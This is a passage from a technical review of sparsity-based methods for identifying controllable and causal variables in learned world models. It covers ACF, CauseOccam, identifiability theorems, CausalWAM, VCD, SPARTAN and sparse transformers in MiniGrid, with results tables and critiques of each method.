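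Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues report that ACF consistently outperformed three other methods. Generalized Contrastive Learning is a standard contrastive method for separating hidden variables. Markov State Abstractions trains on forward and inverse predictions without trying to separate the variables. Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity is closest to CauseOccam, since it penalises both the edges between features and those from actions. In FourRooms, a forward move changes x or y depending on which way the agent is facing. The sparsity method, which assumes one global graph, converged with difficulty, while ACF lets the affected variable change with the state.

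Even so, recovery was far from complete in DoorKey, the hardest environment. These are averages over five runs with different parts of ACF removed:

| Version | Matching score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 | 0.250 |
| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 | 0.192 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.508 | 0.235 |
| Forward and inverse losses only | 0.486 | 0.264 |
| Without the policy loss | 0.463 | 0.230 |
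| Without the forward loss | 0.199 | 0.103 |

The average matching score includes the door's position, which the agent cannot control. If both of the door's coordinates scored zero, the other five features would average about 0.79.

The results also provide only weak evidence for the contrastive loss. Removing it lowered the matching score by 0.057, less than the standard deviation of 0.077 between runs without it. The inverse loss also compares actions, so it may supply some of the same information. Removing the forward loss lowered the score far more. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* has since accepted Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' paper for its 2026 volume.

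### Ghosts, balls and obstacles

Volodin's objection about the ball in Breakout also applies to Ms. Pac-Man. Constraining what actions change should produce good features for the player's position, but it does not constrain the features for the ghosts, the food and the cherry. *Independently Controllable Factors* had already acknowledged that the method could not account for other agents or for changes the environment makes by itself.

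Training for selectivity can also lose an object entirely, which is worse than arranging features badly. In *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, Sawada (2018) trained the original selectivity method on images of a square that the agent controlled and an obstacle that moved at random. The features tracked the square well, but the obstacle disappeared from the reconstructed image, even though Sawada had chosen λ to preserve as many objects as possible. An autoencoder of the same size kept both objects, so the cause was not a lack of capacity. The omission matters because hitting the obstacle sends the square back to its starting point.

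Sawada's remedy is to add a second encoder and reconstructor for whatever the agent does not control, and to sum the outputs of the two reconstructors. The two networks sometimes confused the objects when trained together from scratch, so Sawada trained the controllable part first, relying on its tendency to ignore obstacles. Images with similar features in the second network then had obstacles in similar places. But selectivity does not apply to that network, and the tests did not check whether each of its features matched one coordinate of an obstacle.

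ACF is less likely to lose such objects, because their positions help to identify the true next features in the forward loss, but it does not separate them. If a ghost moves in the same way whether Pac-Man turns or waits, the probabilities of its movement are the same in both halves of the ratio and cancel. In DoorKey, ACF failed to identify the door's vertical position, while the method that also penalises edges between features partly identified the door's position. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues reply that the agent has to perceive the door but does not need a separate feature for it. That is reasonable if the aim is control, but a person who wants to know why the agent walked to a particular place would still need the door's position.

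Longer policies would bring more objects under the agent's control, though the agent may not be able to control each object independently. For example, a Breakout player can redirect the ball, but only by moving the paddle.

### Actions that change several variables

Volodin also objects that an action can affect more than one meaningful variable. His example is Mountain Car, in which a car has to drive out of a valley. In Cartesian coordinates, the equations are physically natural, but each push changes both the horizontal and the vertical position. If position is measured as distance along the track, each push changes only one position variable, but the dynamics are more complicated because the effect of gravity depends on the slope.

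The example does not clearly favour CauseOccam. Because the car stays on the track, its horizontal position determines its height, so a description that includes both has a redundant variable. That description also needs extra edges, since each push must affect both horizontal and vertical motion. A penalty on edges would therefore also favour distance along the track.

Taxi is a harder case for ACF. The proof requires a state in which each variable has an action that affects it separately, and Taxi has no such state because the passenger changes position only while riding in the moving taxi. ACF still outperformed the methods it was compared with on Taxi, but the theorem does not apply there and so cannot explain the result.

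The choice of actions can also determine which variables the learner finds. Suppose the four moves in the grid world were all diagonal, with each coordinate stopping separately at the walls. On a large grid, selectivity would be higher for x + y and x − y, because most moves would change just one of them. But x and y would still need fewer edges. They need only six, since two of the four moves are enough to tell right from left and two to tell up from down. The diagonal features need at least ten, because what happens at a wall depends on both features.

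Volodin presents CauseOccam as an extension of the action-based approach, and argues that if an environment has variables such that each action changes only one of them, CauseOccam will find them too. His experiment with five counters is a counterexample. Each action raises exactly one counter, yet CauseOccam replaced one of the counters with elapsed time because this gave a graph with fewer edges. The total selectivity is 5 for the five counters but 3 for four counters and elapsed time, since any action that raises one of the four also increases elapsed time. A learner that maximised selectivity would have kept the fifth counter.

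## When sparsity provably identifies the true variables

In VectorIncrement, a penalty on edges and a score for selectivity favour different variables, and neither establishes which variables a learner should find or when it is guaranteed to find them. Researchers treat this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data and stated assumptions determine the true variables, except for their order and the scale of each.

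### Many descriptions fit the same images

Without further assumptions, a learner cannot identify the true variables from observations alone. It can replace its features with any reversible mixture of them, as long as the reconstructor and the dynamics model undo the mixing. Every prediction stays the same, so no amount of data can show which features are the true variables. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this impossibility result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019).

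It does not help enough to require that each feature follow its own equation with its own independent noise. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, give a family of counterexamples. A small one has two variables and one action a:

next z₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + a + noise,
next z₂ = 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise.

Suppose the two noise terms are independent, normally distributed and equally large. The sum u = z₁ + z₂ and the difference v = z₁ − z₂ then follow

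next u = 0.8u + a + noise,
next v = 0.2v + a + noise,

and their noise terms are independent as well. Both descriptions fit any data equally well, but the original has five edges and the new one has four. A learner that minimises edges would choose u and v even if the designer had built the environment from z₁ and z₂. A theorem that justifies sparsity therefore has to exclude environments like this one.

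### The conditions of the theorem

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, proved the first such theorem. Their method also learns an encoder and a masked graph together, and they describe CauseOccam as a very similar, independent proposal without a formal analysis of identifiability. They assume that the data arise in two steps:

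o = g(z) + noise,
p(next z | past, actions) = product over i of p(next z_i | parents of z_i).

Here z is the list of true variables, and g is the rendering function that turns them into an observation. The second line means that the variables are independent of one another given the past, so no variable affects another within the same time step. In the simplest case, each variable's next value is normally distributed with constant variance and a mean μ_i that depends on the variable's parents.

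Besides a perfect fit to the data, the theorem has four main conditions:

- The rendering is smooth and reversible, so the image determines every variable. This fails if one object hides another, or if a single frame has to show a velocity. The learner must also know the number of variables. Together these requirements rule out packing the whole state into one number, since no smooth, reversible function turns two continuous coordinates into one.
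- Effects vary enough. If an action affects m variables, there must be m situations in which its effects on them are linearly independent. An action that always pushes two variables by the same amount fails, because a learner could describe it as acting on their sum alone. A similar condition applies to the edges between variables.
- The learned graph has no more edges than the true one.
- The true graph satisfies a graphical criterion.

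The example with z₁ and z₂ breaks the second condition. There are four edges between its variables, so the matrix of their effects would have to take four linearly independent values in different situations, but it is the same in all of them.

The graphical criterion requires, for every variable i, that

The condition is that i is the only variable that is a parent of every child of i, a child of every parent of i, and affected by every action that affects i: [∩ Pa(j) over the children j of i] ∩ [∩ Ch(j) over the parents j of i] ∩ [∩ Ch(ℓ) over the actions ℓ that affect i] = {i}.

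Pa(j) is the set of variables that affect j, Ch(j) is the set that j affects, and ∩ gives the members that sets share. In words, no other variable may affect everything i affects, depend on everything i depends on, and also respond to every action i responds to.

In the grid world, x affects only its own next value, which no other feature affects. The first bracket for x is therefore {x}, which satisfies the criterion for x, and the same reasoning works for y. The actions alone would also satisfy the criterion, because left changes only x and up changes only y. In a fully connected graph of two variables, each variable affects both, depends on both and responds to every action. All three brackets therefore contain both variables, so the criterion fails.

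*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains why this failure is unavoidable. If the true graph already has every possible edge, mixing the variables cannot add edges, so a limit on the number of edges cannot rule out mixed variables. The paper also adapts the theorem to hidden physical parameters such as masses, and shows that graphs that change with the state can satisfy a weaker criterion.

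A graph can have many edges and still meet the criterion, as long as every variable depends on its own past and no pair of variables has effects in both directions. Lachapelle and colleagues give the example of a tree, a robot and a ball. The robot can run into the tree, and the ball can bounce off both, but the ball does not move the robot and nothing moves the tree. Their positions are therefore identifiable without any information about actions. Selectivity requires each variable to have its own action, but this criterion does not. With three variables and three actions, each action can affect a different pair of variables, because any two of those pairs have only one variable in common.

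### Why mixing adds edges

The proof is easiest to follow for normally distributed variables with a variance of one. If the true model and a learned model fit the data equally well, and the means vary in every direction, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the true variables are a linear function of the learned features ẑ:

z = Lẑ + b,

where L is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector. The means of the two models are then related by μ̂ = Lᵀμ + c. Changing one entry ℓ of the action and subtracting removes the constant c:

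change in μ̂ = Lᵀ (change in μ).

The left side can be non-zero only for features that have an edge from ℓ in the learned graph. The right side applies L to the effects of ℓ on the true variables, so if ℓ affects z_i and L links z_i to a learned feature, ℓ must also have an edge to that feature. Two effects might cancel in one situation, but the condition on varied effects ensures that in at least one situation they do not.

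The rows and columns of any invertible matrix can be paired so that every paired entry is non-zero. Each true variable therefore has a learned partner with all its edges, so the learned graph has at least as many edges as the true one. If the learned graph isn't allowed any extra edges, the two graphs must be the same apart from the order of the variables. L can then link z_i to the partner of another variable z_j only if every action that affects z_i also affects z_j. A similar argument covers the edges between variables. Under the criterion, no such z_j exists, so each true variable matches one learned feature. The same reasoning explains why x + y and x − y needed more edges than x and y in the grid world.

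### Which variables stay mixed

Many environments fail the criterion somewhere, for example because two objects push each other. The 2021 theorem has no guarantee for such cases. The 2024 paper replaces it with a result for any graph without effects inside a time step, and also drops the assumption that the probabilities have a particular form, such as the normal distribution. Under similar conditions on the rendering, the variety of effects and the number of edges, Lachapelle and colleagues prove this rule:

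*The learned feature for variable i can contain information from variable j only if j has every edge that i has.*

The edges are the ones whose number the learner limits: those from actions, those between variables, or both. Lachapelle and colleagues call the result partial disentanglement when some variables separate and others may not. The tree, robot and ball illustrate the possibilities:

| True edges that the learner uses | Clean features | Possibly mixed features |
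|---|---|---|
| One action, which affects the robot | robot | tree, ball |
| Each object affects itself; the tree affects the robot and the ball; the robot affects the ball | tree, robot, ball | none |
| The same, but the ball also affects the robot | tree | robot and ball with each other |
| The third graph together with the action on the robot | tree, robot | ball, which may contain the robot |

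The third row could describe a robot that follows the ball. The robot and the ball now have the same parents and the same children, so the edges between objects don't distinguish them. Adding the action separates the robot's feature from the ball's position, because the action has an edge to the robot but not to the ball. The ball's feature may still contain the robot's position, since the robot has all of the ball's edges.

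The rule sets an upper limit on mixing. For example, in the first row it permits the tree's feature to be the sum of the tree's position and the robot's. But that sum would share the robot's random noise with the robot's own feature, so the two features would not be independent given the past. The theorem requires this independence in the learned model too.

Someone interpreting a model can use the rule to identify which features to trust. A researcher who knows roughly how an environment works can draw the likely graph and see in advance which variables might not be identified. Using a learned graph is less reliable, because it matches the true graph only if the theorem's other conditions hold, and the data cannot confirm all of them.

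### Simulations with and without the penalty

Lachapelle and colleagues trained their model on simulated data with and without the sparsity penalty, a comparison that Volodin's thesis lacks. A randomly initialised neural network turned ten true variables into observations of 20 numbers. Two of the four datasets had effects over time but no actions, and the other two had ten action entries but no effects over time. In each pair, one dataset's graph linked each variable only to itself or to one action, and the other's graph was more complicated.

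The learner was a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each observation as a probability distribution over features and then reconstructs the observation. Lachapelle and colleagues learned a probability for each edge using Gumbel-Softmax. Volodin had rejected this method because it keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. They evaluated the learned features with two scores. R² measures how well a linear combination of all the features predicts each true variable. The mean correlation coefficient pairs each true variable with a single feature and averages the correlations. A model with a high R² and a low mean correlation coefficient has the information about the true variables, but its features mix those variables together.

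Without the sparsity penalty, Lachapelle and colleagues' model performed about as well as most of the competing methods. With a suitable penalty, it beat them by a clear margin on the correlation score, and the learned graph came closer to the true one. This held on all four datasets, with five runs for each setting. A penalty that is too weak leaves too many edges in the graph, and one that is too strong removes real ones. Lachapelle and colleagues chose the strength without consulting the true variables, using a ranking method restricted to graphs with at least ten edges.

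Other experiments deliberately violated the assumptions. When the graph failed the criterion, the penalty still raised the correlation score, but by less. The penalty did not help when the effects over time varied too little, as the example with z₁ and z₂ predicts. The 2024 paper also tests both kinds of graph, and adds a score, R_con, that measures how closely the mixing in a learned model follows the pattern the theory allows.

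These experiments are the best evidence so far that limiting the number of edges can by itself separate variables. However, the data came from simulations built to match the theory, the inputs were lists of 20 numbers instead of images, and the correct number of features was supplied.

### Why CauseOccam could replace a counter with time

VectorIncrement satisfies the graphical criterion because each counter depends only on itself and its own action. Yet CauseOccam replaced one counter with elapsed time. The theorem counts only edges into the features, which gives ten edges for the five counters and nine for the description with time. If all the theorem's conditions held, any graph that fits the data would contain a copy of the true one, so none could have fewer edges. The environment must therefore violate at least one condition, and it violates several.

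One concerns the actions. The proof compares two actions that differ in a single entry, such as doing something and doing nothing. In VectorIncrement, exactly one of the five entries is 1 at every step, so no two allowed actions differ in only one entry. If the agent could also do nothing, the sum of the counters would no longer rise at every step and would depend on all five entries. Four counters and the sum would then need 14 edges, compared with ten for the five counters, so a limit on these edges would favour the five counters. CauseOccam could still choose differently, because its penalty also includes edges into the reward and the end of the episode.

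Relabelling the actions does not fix the problem. If a researcher represents the fifth action by five zeros, each other action, compared with the fifth, raises one counter by 1 and lowers the fifth counter by 1. These two changes are always in the same proportion, so the condition on varied effects fails.

The transitions are also deterministic, while the theorem requires each variable to have its own randomness. The 2024 version requires every value to be possible at every step. Noise alone would rule out the description with time, because if each counter had a small random error, the sum would share the errors of the four counters next to it, and the features would not be independent given the past. Finally, the counters are whole numbers, not continuous quantities. Each one also affects its own next value in exactly the same way at every step, so the edges between features do not vary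 enough for the theorem.

Most of these problems are common in the environments from earlier sections. The basic grid world also has whole-number positions, deterministic moves and exactly one move per step. CauseOccam's success there is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it. Volodin's restriction to deterministic environments removed randomness, which is one of the things that help identify variables.

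### CausalWAM: separating what causes an action

A robot that stacks blocks needs to base its actions on the blocks and the gripper and ignore the tablecloth. It doesn't need separate features for everything in view. Cheng and colleagues apply sparsity to this narrower problem of selecting the information relevant to actions. They study world action models, which learn from demonstrations to predict future images and produce actions. Prediction requires information about the whole scene, and an action generator that shares this information may come to rely on irrelevant parts of it.

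They assume that each observation is a reversible function of hidden variables s, and that the demonstrated action is

a = π(s, η),

where η is noise. The edges run from variables to the action taken at the same moment, so they describe how the demonstrator chooses, rather than what an action does to the world. The action-relevant variables are those that can change a. A tablecloth may be correlated with the positions of the blocks in the demonstrations and still be irrelevant by this definition.

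The proof resembles the earlier one. Without a limit on edges, a model that fits the demonstrations depends on at least as many variables as the real action rule. If the learned rule can have no more edges than the real one, the features it uses are a reversible function of only the action-relevant variables. The result needs no assumption about how the scene changes over time, but it requires the derivatives of each action dimension to vary in as many independent directions as that dimension has causes. An action that depends on s₁ and s₂ only through their sum fails this condition. The result also assumes that the learned and real rules give the same action for the same noise, which is stronger than requiring the same distribution of actions.

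The theorem separates the relevant variables from the rest as a group, but not necessarily from each other. For example, the positions of two blocks may remain mixed. Cheng and colleagues name this as the main limitation.

Their simulation has 20 variables, four of which determine an eight-number action. The learner selected the four features with the largest weights in its action rule. In five runs with the sparsity penalty, these features predicted the relevant variables with an average R² of 0.996. They predicted the other 16 variables no better than the four true variables did. When the simulation had several hidden environments, the full set of 20 features predicted those 16 variables with an R² 0.64 to 0.68 higher than the four true variables did. Setting the 16 unselected features to zero multiplied the action error by 1.7, while setting the four selected features to zero multiplied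 it by about 55.

This simulation is a weak test of the theorem. Without the penalty, the four selected features already reached an R² of 0.988, and the researchers told the learner how many to select. Each variable also had five observation numbers to itself, so the observations hardly mixed the variables. The simulated action is a fixed weighted sum of the four variables, multiplied by a factor that depends on a hidden regime. Its derivatives therefore always point in the same direction, which breaks the theorem's condition on variety. Linear algebra alone can account for the result, because if eight action numbers depend linearly on four variables in four independent ways, any four features that reproduce them linearly must contain the same information.

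For real robots, Cheng and colleagues modified Cosmos 3, a pretrained world action model from NVIDIA. The model represents images and instructions as tokens, short lists of numbers that each describe a small part of the input. A new component, the router, gives every token a weight for each part of the planned action and adds the weighted result to the action generator. The penalty is

0.01 × (1 − total weight on the k highest-weighted tokens),

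averaged over the parts of the action, so it pushes the router to concentrate on a few tokens. The original dense path from the images to the action remains in place.

On 17 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 100 attempts each, the average success rate rose from 24 to 43 per cent. The rate rose on 13 tasks and fell on four. Success at moving an object from the sink to the counter rose from 24 to 74 per cent, while success at closing a toaster oven door fell from 51 to 37 per cent. A real Franka robot arm stacked cubes in most of 50 trials with the router and in fewer than half without it.

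Cheng and colleagues then limited what the action generator could see on the four tasks where the system did best:

| Visual tokens available | Average success |
|---|---|
| All | 71.3% |
| Only those the router selected | 60.3% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 24.5% |

The router therefore finds tokens that matter. In most of the frames the researchers show, its weight falls on the object being moved and its target, although it sometimes spreads to the robot arm or the wall. But the theorem does not cover this system, because a token is not a variable and the penalty does not restrict the dense path. The comparison model also lacked both the router and the penalty, so the extra path to the action generator may explain the higher success rates even without sparsity.

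### True variables without names

In all these theorems, the "true" variables are the ones in the assumed data model. Lachapelle and colleagues suppose that each of these variables carries interpretable information, such as an object's position or colour, but their proof doesn't use this assumption, so it applies to any variables that satisfy the conditions. The agent with four diagonal moves from the previous section becomes an example if we put it on an open plane, let it also stay still, and add a little independent noise of equal size in x and y. A learner that met the requirements would recover x + y and x − y, even if everyone watching described the agent's position by x and y.

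The theorems also leave every feature unlabelled. In the 2024 version, a feature may be any smooth, reversible function of its variable. For example, the third feature might be the ball's position, measured from right to left on a scale that stretches towards one edge. A person has to discover this by watching how the feature changes as the ball moves. Volodin hoped that a few labelled examples would be enough. This is more plausible when each feature matches one variable, since the person can name the features one at a time. It is less plausible for the group that CausalWAM identifies, where a single feature may combine the positions of two blocks and the state of the gripper.

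## SPARTAN: causal graphs that change with the situation

Two billiard balls affect each other only when they collide. A global graph has to hold in every state, so it must either include edges between the balls that have no effect almost all the time, or leave them out and mispredict every collision. With ten balls, any two of which might collide, the global graph needs all 100 possible edges, counting one from each ball to itself. A local graph, which describes only the present moment, needs ten edges when no balls are touching and twelve when two of them collide.

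A graph that connects every variable to every other does not show which variables matter to which, and a sparsity penalty cannot thin it if every edge is needed in some situation. SPARTAN therefore selects a new set of edges at each step and penalises the average number used.

### The predecessor with one fixed graph

The idea grew out of a system with a global graph. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, trained an encoder, a reconstructor and one masked predictor per feature together, much as CauseOccam does. Their system, VCD, also learns from several versions of the same environment whose dynamics differ in a few places, such as a stronger spring or a heavier particle. A second mask records which features follow a changed rule in which version. Training maximises

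fit to the data − λ_G × (number of edges) − λ_I × (number of changed rules).

The second penalty reflects the assumption that a change in the world usually alters only a few mechanisms. VCD also assumes that the graph is the same in every version.

In the test environment, four particles attract or repel one another, and an action pushes one of them. When VCD learned from images, one of its features matched the horizontal position of a single particle. In a dense model that started from the same encoder, that feature represented the same particle but did not align with either axis. Lei and colleagues point out that bouncing off a wall is separable only in horizontal and vertical coordinates, so these coordinates have sparser dynamics, as in the grid world.

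VCD could also locate a change from a single trajectory. In a version where the observations were mixed particle positions instead of images, the researchers put a new constraint on one particle. VCD identified the one feature whose rule had changed, the particle's vertical position, and could reuse its other rules. One graph suits this environment because the forces between the particles act all the time. It would not suit billiards, where balls affect each other only when they collide.

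### Attention that is either on or off

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) replaces the fixed mask with one that depends on the current state. Its model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which tokens exchange information through attention. Each token is a list of numbers that describes one object. In the video game Pong, for example, the two paddles, the ball and the score each have their own token.

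In every layer, the network computes three further lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between the query of object i and the key of object j determines the probability that i receives information from j:

A_ij = 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−q_i · k_j)), and 0 otherwise.

With a single layer, the prediction for object i is then

next s_i = F(s_i + sum over j of A_ij w_ij v_j),

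where w_ij is the ordinary attention weight, a positive number that is larger for better matches. Since queries and keys come from the current tokens, A can have an edge between two balls that are about to collide and none when they are far apart. SPARTAN trains these switches with Gumbel-Softmax. The weights w_ij are calculated over all tokens, including those that are switched off, so a disconnected object can still slightly change how strongly the others count.

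An ordinary transformer has only attention weights from which to read a local graph, and Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) had proposed ignoring all weights below a threshold. Lei and colleagues object that the one object that matters may have a smaller weight than irrelevant objects, in which case no threshold gives the right graph. The same weakness ruled out soft masks for CauseOccam.

### Counting edges across layers

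With several layers, information can travel from one object to another through a third, even if no single layer connects them directly. SPARTAN therefore counts routes through the whole network. For L layers, it computes the path matrix

Ā = (A^L + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I),

where A^l is the table of switches in layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which is there because each token also carries its own information forward. Entry Ā_ij is the number of routes from object j to object i, and the local graph has an edge wherever this is at least 1.

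Take three balls a, b and c and two layers. In the first layer, only b receives information from another ball, namely a. In the second, only c does, from b. The path matrix is:

| | from a | from b | from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| to a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| to b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| to c | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 6, including three routes that lead from a ball to itself and cannot be removed. Only two switches are on, but the graph has three edges between different balls because c receives information about a through b. If the two layers swap places, c receives information from b before b has received any from a. The edge from a to c then disappears, and the total falls to 5.

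The sum of the path matrix counts routes through the layers, so it can exceed the number of edges. If b receives information from a in both layers, the entry for that pair is 2, although the graph has only one edge from a to b. With three balls, three layers and every switch on, the sum is 192, while the graph has only nine edges. The penalty therefore discourages duplicate routes as well as additional edges.

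### A limit set by a dense model

If the sparsity penalty has a fixed weight that is too high, SPARTAN collapses to a model with no connections at all. Lei and colleagues avoid this by solving the kind of problem that CauseOccam solves:

minimise the average sum of Ā, subject to prediction error ≤ τ.

CauseOccam's user has to choose the error limits. Lei and colleagues instead train a fully connected model first and set the limit, τ, to the error it reaches, because they expect that removing non-causal edges should not make predictions worse. As in CauseOccam, a multiplier on the error grows while the error is above the limit and shrinks once it no longer is. In the example training curves, the number of edges first rises and then falls, as Volodin had expected.

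With this choice of τ, SPARTAN may have to keep some spurious edges to match the dense model's error if the dense model lowers that error by exploiting accidental correlations.

To represent changed dynamics, SPARTAN adds an extra token alongside the objects and learns a different value of it for each training version of the environment. A route from this token to an object means that the object follows a changed rule in that version. These routes are part of Ā, so the penalty also limits the number of changed rules, as it does in VCD. For an unfamiliar version, SPARTAN keeps the network fixed and uses gradient descent to search for a token value that fits the new data.

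### Graph error and prediction error

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three settings. The first was a version of Pong in which the paddles follow the ball. The second was CREATE, a two-dimensional physics simulator with balls, walls, ladders that balls climb and cannons that fire them. The third was real traffic from the Waymo Open Dataset, in scenes with roughly 50 vehicles and 800 map lines. The task there was to predict one vehicle's path for nine seconds from at most one second of history.

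The main baseline was a transformer without a sparsity penalty. For this model, the researchers chose the attention threshold that gave the best match to the true graph, an advantage it would not have in practice. In the two simulated settings, they also tested a model with one learned global graph, similar to VCD's. Graph error in the table is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges by which the learned graph differs from the reference, averaged over the data. Lower values are better throughout the table.

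| | SPARTAN | Transformer | Global graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph error, Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| Graph error, CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Graph error, traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |
| Prediction error, Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| Prediction error, CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Prediction error, traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |

SPARTAN and the ordinary transformer predict about equally well in Pong and in traffic, but their graphs are very different. In one Pong frame, the transformer's graph has an edge from the score to the ball, although the score does not affect the ball in the game. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that a dense model's attention pattern is a causal graph. The reference for traffic is weaker than for the other two because it consists of people's judgements about which vehicles matter, and Lei and colleagues call these judgements subjective.

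Another test, which Roelofs and colleagues (2022) proposed for traffic models, removes objects that have no influence on the predicted one and measures how much the prediction error changes. In traffic, the ordinary transformer's error changed by about 33 per cent. Roelofs and colleagues had reduced the change to 22 per cent by adding training data designed for the purpose, and SPARTAN's error changed by less than that. The global graph did well in Pong, where the true graph is nearly the same at every step, but its error changed by 74 per cent in CREATE, where the true graph depends much more on the state. Like the test with moved markers at the robot's table, this one favours a correct sparse graph by design.

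Lei and colleagues also gave each model five trajectories from an environment with changed dynamics. Some of these environments had appeared in training, and others were new. The new Pong environments combined familiar changes, such as a ball that curves and a paddle that moves away from it. The new CREATE environments had different numbers of objects, which a fixed graph cannot represent. SPARTAN had the lowest error in all of them, and in familiar environments it often did as well as if it had been given the environment's identity.

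Sparsity may not be the only reason. SPARTAN adjusted a single token, while the ordinary transformer had to adjust its weights, which makes it easier to overfit five trajectories. Testing a dense transformer that also adjusted only a token would separate the two effects. The token can also only express changes related to those in the training data. Lei and colleagues give the example of a ball that starts to teleport. There might be no value of the token that describes this, while a model that adjusts its weights could eventually learn it.

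### What SPARTAN receives

SPARTAN needs its objects identified in advance. In the simulated settings, the researchers supplied a mask marking each object's pixels, and a separate network compressed each masked image into a token. The images of balls also included their recent positions, so a single observation showed their velocity. The traffic data already listed every vehicle's position, heading and speed. For training on the simulations, the researchers labelled each transition with the version of the environment it came from, but did not indicate which objects had changed.

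An edge therefore connects two objects, not two variables. The graph can show that the ball affects the left paddle, and a person can read this because somebody marked the ball and the paddle beforehand. It does not show that the paddle follows the ball's height, because the height is encoded somewhere in the 32 numbers of the ball's token. Lei and colleagues leave to future work whether a penalty on local edges could separate such variables if the encoder were trained at the same time.

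*SPARTAN* also does not claim that the data determine the local graph when the number of objects varies. The 2024 version has "Learning Local Causation" in its title. The NeurIPS 2025 version has "Attending to What Matters" instead, and its abstract describes what the model learns as "context-dependent interaction graphs". This description is more cautious and fits the evidence better, because the model finds edges by how useful they are for prediction and never chooses an action to test one.

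### When local graphs identify hidden parameters

A theorem about local graphs does exist for a related problem. Baumgartner and colleagues consider physical parameters, such as masses and spring strengths, that stay constant during a trajectory but differ between trajectories. The system's state is given. An encoder reads a whole trajectory and outputs the parameters, and a second network uses them to predict each next state. The graph's edges run from the parameters to the parts of the state they influence.

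For a single global graph, the criterion is a shorter version of the one for variables: for every parameter i, the only parameter that influences everything i influences must be i itself. If the graph varies with the state, the parameters have to satisfy the constraints from every local graph at once:

[∩ over local graphs l] [∩ Pa_l(a) over the children a of i in graph l] = {i}.

Pa_l(a) is the set of parameters that influence part a of the state in graph l. Each additional local graph can only remove candidates from the intersection, so a parameter that is separate in one situation is separate in all of them. The theorem keeps the earlier conditions on the number of edges, the variety of effects and the known number of variables, which are parameters here. It also requires that the system's states not be split into regions that no trajectory can cross between.

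The four test environments show what the local criterion adds. In one, local particle, a particle tied to the origin by a spring moves in a plane, with separate damping for horizontal and vertical motion. When the spring is taut, it affects motion in both directions. Horizontal damping affects only horizontal motion, which the spring also affects, so a global graph does not rule out a damping feature that also depends on the spring's strength. Near the origin, the spring goes slack and damping is the only influence on motion in each direction, which separates the two damping parameters.

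In the dual particle environment, a second particle with no spring always provides the same information, so a global graph is enough. It is also enough in the springs environment, where six springs connect four masses, one for each pair.

Bounce has five balls of different masses that collide. When balls 1 and 2 collide, both masses affect both balls, so the local graph doesn't distinguish the two masses. The same is true of masses 1 and 3 when balls 1 and 3 collide. The intersection of these two graphs contains only mass 1, which identifies it. Identifying any of the masses requires more than one moment, and the different collisions together are enough to identify all five.

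Baumgartner and colleagues compared four networks for predicting the next state, with eight runs each. All reconstructed the trajectories about equally well. The scores for matching each learned parameter to a true one came out as follows:

| Environment | Sufficient criterion | VCD's fixed graph | SPARTAN's local graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual particle | global | close to perfect | close to perfect |
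| Springs | global | close to perfect | close to perfect |
| Local particle | local only | partial | high |
| Bounce | local only | fails | high |

The theory predicts VCD's partial success with the local particle, since a global graph separates the spring from the damping but not the damping from the spring. In bounce, a transformer without a sparsity penalty also scored well. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention already tends somewhat towards sparse connections, which may be enough in simple cases. Only SPARTAN did well in all four. The theorem assumes that the dynamics change smoothly, which is not true of colliding balls, so it does not guarantee the result for bounce.

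Training needed an extra penalty on very large attention scores. The pressure to remove edges begins once the model predicts well. Without this penalty, attention may by then be so sharp that gradients vanish and the features can no longer reorganise.

The learned parameters were also easy to interpret. In dual particle, changing one of them weakened the spring and had no effect on the particle without a spring. In a dense model, changing one parameter altered everything. A person could label each of SPARTAN's parameters by changing it and watching the simulation, without consulting the graph.

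### Sparse attention in a grid world

Ebersberger's (2025) master's thesis from Delft, *Using Sparse Transformers as World Models to Improve Generalization*, applies a simpler penalty to an environment designed for reinforcement learning. Ebersberger trained transformers to predict the next state and the reward in MiniGrid mazes of nine by nine cells. The transformers use one token for each cell and one for the reward, 82 in total. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward.

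Each token's outgoing attention weights always add up to one, so an L1 penalty on all of them would be constant. Ebersberger therefore penalises only the weights between different tokens, which shifts unneeded weight back to the token itself. The model also sets weights below 0.1 to zero, so that later layers cannot amplify them.

With training data from only two mazes and a fifth of the possible transitions in them, the models made these shares of correct predictions in ten new mazes:

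| | Sparse transformer | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole transition, moving forward | 28% | 9% |
| Whole transition, turning | 80% | 33% |
| Contents of every cell | 93% | 38% |
| The agent's position | 67% | 62% |

Most of the gain came from predicting no change in the rest of the maze. Accuracy stayed about the same when Ebersberger gave every cell a different code in the next state, so the gain did not come just from copying cells. With four mazes, the sparse model was correct in 80 per cent of cases and the ordinary one in 69 per cent, and the sparse model's results varied much less between runs. Its advantage disappeared with more data and hardly existed in familiar mazes.

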